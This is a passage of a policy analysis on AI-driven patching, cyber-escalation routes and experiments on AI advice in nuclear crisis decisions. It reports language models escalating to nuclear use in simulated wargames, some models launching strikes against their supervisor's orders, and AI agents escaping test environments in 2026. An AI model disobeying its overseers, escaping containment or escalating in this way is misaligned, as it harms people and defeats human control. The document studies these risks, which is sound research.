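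The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The press gave more weight to an indirect link through patching. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the NSA connected outages with fixes for flaws that AI had found. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) treats the outages as failures of reliability. Several outages in a week are weak evidence of a common cause, because large organisations often have outages and journalists look harder for them after the first.

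As far as anyone has disclosed, people decided to install these updates, so the outages are evidence about hurried maintenance rather than defensive software acting alone.

### Patching now or testing first

AI increases the number of patches as well as the speed of attacks. The NCSC chief has observed that a single update now often fixes hundreds of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The project that maintains the Linux kernel, on which many servers run, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. If each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an outage, 100 fixes a month carry a 1% risk of an outage and 1,000 carry a risk of almost 10%. Outages could therefore increase even if patch quality stayed the same.

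Suppose an untested patch has a 4% chance of causing an outage, each day of testing halves that chance, and a break-in does ten times as much damage as an outage. The table shows the total expected damage from both risks, as a percentage of the damage from one outage. The three columns show results for different daily chances of a break-in through the unpatched flaw.

| Days of testing | 0.01% a day | 0.1% a day | 1% a day |
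|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 5.1 | 50.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 7.0 | 70.0 |

On these invented numbers, five days of testing is best for a flaw that attackers mostly ignore, but a flaw under active attack needs a patch at once, so one deadline for every patch would be a mistake. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use and sets deadlines for civilian agencies to fix them. Former security officials have warned that pressure to patch quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

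Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a report by Google that hackers now use AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Publishing a patch therefore endangers everybody who has not yet installed it, and five days may be too long to spend testing a newly released patch.

Armed forces have another reason to patch flaws promptly, since an enemy who finds one can save it for the first day of a war. Forces can schedule patching for a quiet week, but in the worst case they put it off until a crisis and then have to patch everything at once.

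In January 2009, a self-spreading program called Conficker got into the French navy's network through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier but the navy had not yet patched. The navy cut off parts of the network to stop it. According to French press reports, this helped to ground some naval fighters because crews could not download their flight plans.

Installing updates promptly can also cause harm. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in genuine updates from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed them. Customers who delayed updating would have been safer, but a few days of testing would probably not have helped, because the code stayed inactive for about two weeks.

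### Routes to escalation

An outage or a break-in could help to start a war in at least four ways.

| Route | What has happened | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attribution | Officials suspected the wrong country | A force retaliates against it |
| Automatic counter-action | Defensive software disrupted outsiders' computers | The owner is a state and strikes back |
| Defensive shutdown | A navy's own quarantine reportedly grounded aircraft | A shutdown blinds nuclear warning and looks like an attack |
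| Intrusion into a shared system | A wartime attack spread to other countries | A nuclear power takes it for preparation for a nuclear strike |

**Attribution.** In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders got into hundreds of American military computers. Some of the traffic came through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two Californian teenagers and a young Israeli. Investigators had time to identify them because nobody had authorised an immediate response.

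Intruders can also plant false evidence. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues that pointed to North Korea. Researchers who examined it by hand found that one of the clues was forged, and Western governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. Software that identified attackers by comparing code might well have attributed the attack to North Korea within seconds. AI could also help by searching the evidence for contradictions, if its users give it time.

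In September 1998, protesters used a program to flood a Pentagon website with requests. The Pentagon reportedly responded by sending the protesters' browsers a small program that crashed the browsers. This is the clearest public case of an automated military response outside the military's own network.

In 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, a program that broke into computers, deleted a hostile program called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. It was effectively an automated defender that spread across networks regardless of the boundaries between them. Although it was apparently meant to help, it created so much traffic that it badly slowed the US Navy's main internal network.

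In 2014 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described an NSA program called MonsterMind, which he said could block attacks and retaliate automatically. The government never confirmed this. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through other people's computers, so a counterattack might hit a hospital in an uninvolved country. DARPA has openly funded research with a related risk. Its HACCS programme aimed to build software agents that enter third parties' infected computers and disable the malware there. Such agents would have to identify whose computer they were in, and the owner might mistake them for an attack.

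**Entanglement.** The physicist James Acton argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that nuclear powers increasingly use the same command and warning systems for conventional and nuclear war. American infrared satellites, for example, watch for a nuclear attack but also help shoot down conventional missiles in a regional war. An enemy might disable the satellites' ground stations to get its conventional missiles through. The United States would then lose part of its nuclear warning and might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. This would be inadvertent escalation, since the enemy may not have considered nuclear war.

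The purpose of a cyber intrusion can be harder to judge than that of a bombing, because an intruder who only wants to read messages may need the same access as one who plans to switch the system off. If automated defence discovers an intruder in a satellite control network during a crisis, the early warning gives staff a chance to remove the intruder, but it also alarms leaders when they are least likely to believe a harmless explanation.

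An attack on a shared system can spread to its other users. An hour before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems on a network that the Ukrainian military used. The attack also cut the remote connection to 5,800 German wind turbines. As far as anyone knows, it did not affect nuclear forces.

A defensive shutdown of a warning system could be mistaken for an enemy attack. In October 2010, a hardware fault cut an American launch control system's normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about an hour. Officials found an improperly installed circuit card and no sign of an attack. There was no crisis at the time. According to Blair, NORAD's practice in a nuclear crisis was to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a sign of attack. Patching reportedly took the NSA's network offline. If a hurried patch did the same to a warning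 system during a crisis, staff might have only minutes to prove that the patch had caused the outage.

No such chain of events is publicly known to have occurred. Nuclear forces have backup communications and several kinds of sensors, and rival states have hacked one another for decades without starting a war. That record is reassuring about ordinary espionage, but it is weaker evidence about an intrusion into nuclear command during a war, which researchers have so far had to study through wargames.

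### Slower updates and narrower powers

After July 2024, CrowdStrike began to release files like the faulty one in stages. Suppose a company sends an update to 0.1% of 8.5 million computers, then to 1%, 10% and finally all of them, with an hour between stages. A fault that crashes machines immediately would hit about 8,500 computers if the company stopped the release before the second stage. An update with no fault would take three hours to reach most of the computers.

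That wait is reasonable for most patches. In the worst column of the patching table, three hours of exposure does about 1.3% as much damage as an outage, while an untested patch does 4%. Staging therefore reduces total damage if it prevents more than about a third of the damage from bad patches. It works badly against a worm like Slammer, which spread in only ten minutes. It also cannot catch every fault, since the defect behind Microsoft's outage stayed hidden for months after the company began installing the fix.

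Rollback means returning to the previous version of the software. It works best if the computer keeps the old version and switches back by itself after a failed start, because a crashed machine cannot download a repair. But rolling back a security patch reopens the flaw, so operators may have to keep the machine off the network until they have a better patch. Disconnection is less disruptive than a crash for an office computer, but almost as disruptive for a radar.

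A force can also limit what its defensive software may isolate. The software might cut off an ordinary laptop for 15 minutes, after which the block expires unless an analyst renews it. For warning and command systems, it could alert an operator and block only the suspicious connection. An intruder who reaches one of those systems would then have more time there, but the limits also protect against an enemy who deliberately sets off alarms to make the force disconnect its own systems.

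The case for speed is weakest for action against computers abroad. Blocking hostile traffic at the edge of one's own network protects the network almost as quickly as disabling the computer that sent it, and a mistaken block is much easier to undo. If a commander must approve any further action, the attacker may move to another computer before approval comes, but that loss is small compared with attacking the wrong country. Some AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026, so written rules may not be enough to keep agents within these limits. The network itself should block them from reaching other people's systems.

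When warning systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, staff can patch one warning centre while another stays on the old version, and tell nuclear commanders beforehand which screens will go dark and for how long. This prevents a bad patch from disabling both centres at once, although it leaves the second centre vulnerable for longer.

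## Experiments and wargames

In the best controlled comparison so far, West Point cadets followed wrong advice from an AI system less than half as often as civilians of the same age. This is encouraging about future officers, but nobody in the study was tired, frightened or responsible for a real decision. Wargames resemble a crisis more closely but often lack a comparison group. Simulations with language models are cheap to repeat, but they test the software and not the officers who would use it. Few of these studies vary both the AI advice and the time available, so it is unclear whether AI can make up for having less time to decide.

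### An AI adviser for identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a simplified military task. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each.

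In most rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. They read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in training. The researchers also decided at random whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI system, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI and had used it. It was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, which is also part of Horowitz's theory of how trust in a new technology rises and falls.

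The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, whether a person corrects a mistake after good advice or gives up a right answer after bad advice. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. The fall to 16% also rests on a small group, since few participants had much background in AI.

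The experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure either. People with an AI adviser changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, give or take 0.8. But those rounds had both less time and a more obscured picture, and they always came last. The extra changes could come from haste, the worse picture, or boredom after five easier rounds.

### Cadets and civilians

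*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
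|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Cadets made only 20 of these errors in 516 rounds, but the gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. It remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex.

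The true gap may be even wider, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, and cadets were right more often. If both groups were as accurate in these rounds as they were during practice, wrong advice overturned about 35% of the civilians' right answers and 11% of the cadets'.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that cadets were no less prone to algorithm aversion, since both groups failed to switch after correct advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, about 524 rounds should have had AI advice, which is close to the 516 in the analysis. A cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms. The researchers acknowledge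 that their measure cannot separate distrust of the adviser from confidence in one's own answer. The experiment provides good evidence on automation bias but little on algorithm aversion.

Cadets also paid more attention than civilians to whether the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was labelled as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not, while the civilians' rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but in this experiment the label did not indicate whether the advice was right, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random regardless of the label. An officer who trusts a system because it is "tested" relies on the testing having been done well, and the Pentagon has halved the civilian staff of the office that oversees such testing.

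The result is encouraging. Cadets relied on machines less than civilians did, although the researchers had thought future officers might rely on them more because they expect to fight at high speed. Dislike of AI does not explain the difference, since cadets were more likely than civilians to think AI has many beneficial uses. They were, however, less likely to think it is more accurate than people. If training produced both the enthusiasm and the doubt, armed forces could teach them.

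The experiment does not show that training caused the difference between the cadets and the civilians. West Point selects its students, and the participants had volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians had answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. A stronger test would randomly assign half of a class to take the AI course before the experiment and the other half afterwards.

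Taking a survey is also very different from working in a command post. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and mistakes had no consequences for them. The crew of the USS Gettysburg had been through hours of strikes and air defence when it fired on friendly jets. Tired people may well skip the check that gave the cadets their good results, particularly if a colleague is shouting that a missile is coming.

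People may also find it harder to doubt a reliable system than an unreliable one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An experiment with ten rounds of randomly right and wrong advice cannot create the trust people develop in a missile-warning filter that has been right for months.

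The experiment did not test two other kinds of error. The cadets always knew when advice came from an AI system, whereas readers of the false report about a Chinese ship received it as an ordinary intelligence product. The AI adviser also always gave an answer, so the cadets never had to notice a threat that the system had missed, as the Patriot crew at Dhahran would have had to.

### Fifteen minutes as president

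Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation to study time pressure at the top of the chain of command. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the card a US president uses to authenticate a launch order. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they ran the studies between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and policy professionals from Washington.

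The participant plays the president after early warning systems have reported an attack. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Kütt works, explains that the president has 15 minutes to respond and can choose among strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. *'15 minutes to save the world'*, reposted by ISPR, is a Guardian reporter's account of taking part. A voice in his headset told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles, with high confidence that they were heading for the United States. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide in the room had been trained to say nothing.

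Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner and Kütt concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally in this position. They have also deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, so other researchers can check that conclusion (Weiner and Kütt, 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*).

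The simulation resembles a crisis more closely than the aircraft task does, because it includes noise, missing advisers and a terrible choice. But accounts of it give a single time limit of 15 minutes, about twice what the president gets in Blair's timeline. A study with one limit can show that people decide badly in 15 minutes, but not how much their decisions would improve with 20 minutes or worsen with seven.

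The options people are given also affect what they choose. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes research in which many people chose not to launch when "no launch" was an explicit option. When it was absent, most chose some form of retaliation, even if they were deeply uneasy about it. These experiments support the worry that software that drafts a president's options could mislead by leaving out "wait for radar".

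In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, Pogrebna and Paul report on a workshop where military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Such a workshop can suggest how human and machine biases reinforce each other. To measure how often they do, researchers would need many more participants and a group without the AI.

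### Wargames with human players

In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or commanders and respond to a scenario run by umpires. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used one to explore how machine speed might affect conventional conflicts. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) found that players signalled resolve by changing how much their weapons could do on their own. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

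The players made the autonomy setting part of the bargaining, though designers usually think of it as a technical choice about who presses the button. A commander who hands control to a machine gives up the time to reconsider, which makes the threat believable. Schelling described the same logic in his work on brinkmanship. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. Leaders might therefore deliberately shorten their own decision window, knowing that it is dangerous.

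The finding about speed is weaker. A wargame's designers decide how fast the machines act and what triggers them, so the escalation partly reflects their assumptions. Without a matching game in which the same players had slower machines, nobody can tell how much of the escalation speed caused. RAND presented the work as exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios. The fear that fast machines could cause escalation is widespread, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the risks that analysts expect from military AI.

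A second RAND project did make a comparison, but at a much lower level. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted a commercial tabletop game to see how different kinds of robotic combat vehicle would perform in a fight between two companies of troops. They changed the game's rules and engagement statistics to represent AI. Because the rules set the vehicles' abilities, a game like this can show how players would use such vehicles, but not whether real AI would have those abilities.

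The strongest wargame evidence on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comes from Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) put 580 players, in teams, through the same crisis. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's NC3, some learned that their own NC3 was vulnerable to one, and others were in both situations or neither, so the researchers could compare their choices.

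Fear of being hacked did not make teams fire nuclear weapons first, although many theorists had expected it to. Teams that held a cyber weapon were more dangerous, because they trusted it too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Teams vulnerable to hacking sometimes gave lower commanders advance authority to launch, or experimented with automation, so that an enemy could not paralyse them.

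That last reaction matters most for the decision window. Like the builders of the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, these teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by removing a step that people need time to carry out. But the players knew that nobody would die. Because they decided in teams, the game also produced far fewer than 580 independent results. It varied cyber weapons and vulnerability but did not vary how many minutes players had to decide.

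### Language models as players

Since 2023, researchers have also run wargames in which language models make all the decisions. This lets researchers repeat a simulated crisis thousands of times at little cost, which is impossible with generals. Because no officer reads the model's advice, these simulations measure how a model behaves but not how people would use it.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), made this approach well known. Each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The researchers gave every action a severity score, from minus 2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The average scores depend heavily on these weights, because one nuclear strike counted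 as much as 15 acts of military posturing.

Those models are now outdated, but the problem persisted in some newer ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 later models, including GPT-4o and o1. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this.

In the most useful comparison with people, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had teams of national-security experts, 214 people in all, respond to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They then had language models, including GPT-4, simulate the same teams. The models and experts agreed on much, but the models' choices could be more aggressive and changed considerably with the scenario. Payne describes the models as "significantly more aggressive", which is stronger than the original "can be more aggressive".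 The crisis had no nuclear options, so the study doesn't show how the models and experts would have compared on a nuclear decision.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with tactical nuclear use starting at 450, but he showed the models only descriptions of the options, not the scores.

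The 21 games lasted 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. The headline of King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), mentioned only the threats, so it was milder than the paper. Threats and strikes rarely worked, and the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of moves at the nuclear level.

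GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest escalation score | 175 | 900 |

The deadline in Payne's game was the final turn, after which a losing side could no longer recover. It did not reduce the time the model had to think on each turn. A deadline of this kind rewards a last desperate gamble, whereas a president warned of incoming missiles has too little time to find out whether they exist. The result therefore does not prove that a short decision window makes AI advice more dangerous.

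Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so the change in behaviour could come from differences in the stakes. For example, a game with a deadline might involve a threat to the regime's survival, while one without might concern the credibility of an alliance. He points out that each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios, which makes the deadline a plausible explanation. Running every scenario several times with a deadline and several times without would show whether the deadline caused the change.

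The part of the study most relevant to inadvertent escalation has received less attention. Payne's software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that player, so the opponent could not know the action was unintended. At least one such replacement occurred in 86% of the games. Three sides reached all-out nuclear war, two of them by accident. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of limited strikes in the other. The replacements led to all-out war because the players had already escalated so far that only one more step was needed.

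### One model, three different answers

GPT-5.2 also took part in two larger studies, with strikingly different results:

| Design | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis games | Play many turns against a nuclear-armed rival | In 64% of games |
| Strike decision | Make one move against a rival that could not retaliate | In 93% to 100% of runs |
| Multiple-choice benchmark | Recommend one of five options in a crisis | In under 2% of answers |

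*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested the strike decision on nine models in four languages and three scenarios, with 30 runs of each combination. The prompt described an academic game in which the model's leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Launching a strike guaranteed victory at no risk. A high launch rate under these conditions is evidence that a model will follow ruthless instructions, but little evidence of how it would act in an ordinary crisis.

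*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. It varied the countries and the wording and asked every question five times, producing 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use.

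Part of the gap between the crisis games and the benchmark arises because each game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons, while the benchmark scores single decisions. A model that chose nuclear use in 2% of independent decisions would do so at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the test designs, since a game that rewards victory and lets each side provoke the other gives a model more reason to escalate than a single question does. A headline that some percentage of AI models "choose nuclear war" therefore means little without the prompt.

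Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When the two countries were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of Touchent's runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In another scenario, in which its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised this to 93%, while an instruction to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, gave 37%. Neither instruction contained any information about the crisis. Using Japanese does not prevent launches across all models, since five of the nine launched in most runs in every language.

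Jensen and colleagues found that the models' nuclear recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on added sentences about the danger. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily an error, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike increased the rate by at most eight percentage points.

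In the most worrying test for decision support, a model was asked exactly the same question five times. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two command posts with the same software and the same facts could therefore receive opposite advice, and each would see only one confident answer. A simple remedy is to run the question many times and show the officer the spread of answers, which would take little extra time.

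However, agreement between runs does not show that the advice is good. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. The benchmark has no correct answers or human baseline, because experts also disagree about such cases. It also doesn't let models ask for more information, which warning staff did first in most of the historical false alarms.

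Companies have released stronger models since these studies, so the percentages are dated. Newer models may also be less sensitive to prompts, but a force that wants to rely on one would have to test this with the model and instructions it uses.

### What the studies vary

| Study | Who decided | AI advice | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft task, nine countries | 9,000 members of the public | Varied | Varied together with picture quality |
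| Aircraft task, West Point | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Varied | Main results from the easier rounds only |
| Nuclear Biscuit | Students and policy professionals | Not part of the published task | 15 minutes |
| RAND's deterrence game | Wargame players | Players chose how autonomous their weapons were | No separate comparison |
| *Hacking Nuclear Stability* | 580 players in teams | Varied cyber weapons and vulnerability instead | Not varied |
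| Payne's crisis games | Three language models | Nobody received advice | Varied the final turn together with the scenario |
| Strike decision and benchmark | Nine and eight language models | Nobody received advice | Not varied |

The aircraft task comes closest to what is needed, because it has both AI advice and a time limit. But its limits of seven and ten seconds are more typical of air defence than of missile warning, where staff have minutes to call a radar site or compare two screens. Studies of civilian tasks have also combined AI advice with time limits, but their participants lack the training and procedures of a warning crew.

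Experiments that test time pressure and AI advice separately could give the wrong answer. According to Common Dreams, the nuclear policy expert Tong Zhao told reporters that planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are "extremely compressed". If he is right, the same software might help officers who have time to check it and mislead officers who do not. An average over both situations could then show no effect.

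### An experiment on time and AI advice

A direct test would use officers who have served in missile warning or air defence. Each would sit at a simulated console and judge 22 alarms, 20 of them false. Researchers would randomly assign each officer three or six minutes per alarm, and whether to work with an AI adviser. Three minutes is roughly what Blair's timeline allows for assessment.

The adviser would wrongly call three of the 20 false alarms real. The officers would learn this 15% error rate in a training session, as they would know it if a force had tested its software properly. They could always look at the raw data from each sensor, and they could report an alarm as unresolved instead of guessing.

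The main outcome would be false-alarm acceptance, meaning the share of false alarms that officers report as real attacks. These invented results show two ways it could turn out:

| Time for each alarm | Without AI | With AI, if officers keep checking | With AI, if officers in a hurry stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| Three minutes | 12% | 6% | 15% |

If officers keep checking the AI's advice, those with three minutes and AI do as well as those with six minutes and no AI, so the AI makes up for the lost time. If they stop checking when hurried, they copy the AI's errors. The AI then halves the rate at which officers accept false alarms when they have six minutes but raises it when they have three, so evaluators who tested only the six-minute window would approve the system.

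The experiment would need about 700 independent judgements in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the second pattern. Because one officer's judgements tend to resemble one another, a more realistic number is about 2,000 per group, or 100 officers each judging 20 false alarms. In total, it would need about 400 officers for at most about two and a quarter hours each. That is less than twice the number of cadets in the West Point study, but experienced warning officers are much harder to find.

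For the result to be useful, the adviser's errors should fall on alarms that also look real to people, because a mistake on an obvious case is too easy to catch. Researchers should also count missed attacks, since an officer who dismissed every alarm would make no mistakes on the false ones. Two real attacks in 22 alarms is still far more than any warning crew sees, so researchers should not tell the officers the proportion in advance. Even then, the officers would probably expect an attack more readily than they do at work.

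Researchers could hold half of the sessions at the end of a night shift to test whether tired crews check as carefully as the cadets did, though this would require more officers. In another version, they could replace the AI model halfway through, tell the officers only that it had been updated, and measure whether the officers trust the new model just because the old one had been reliable.
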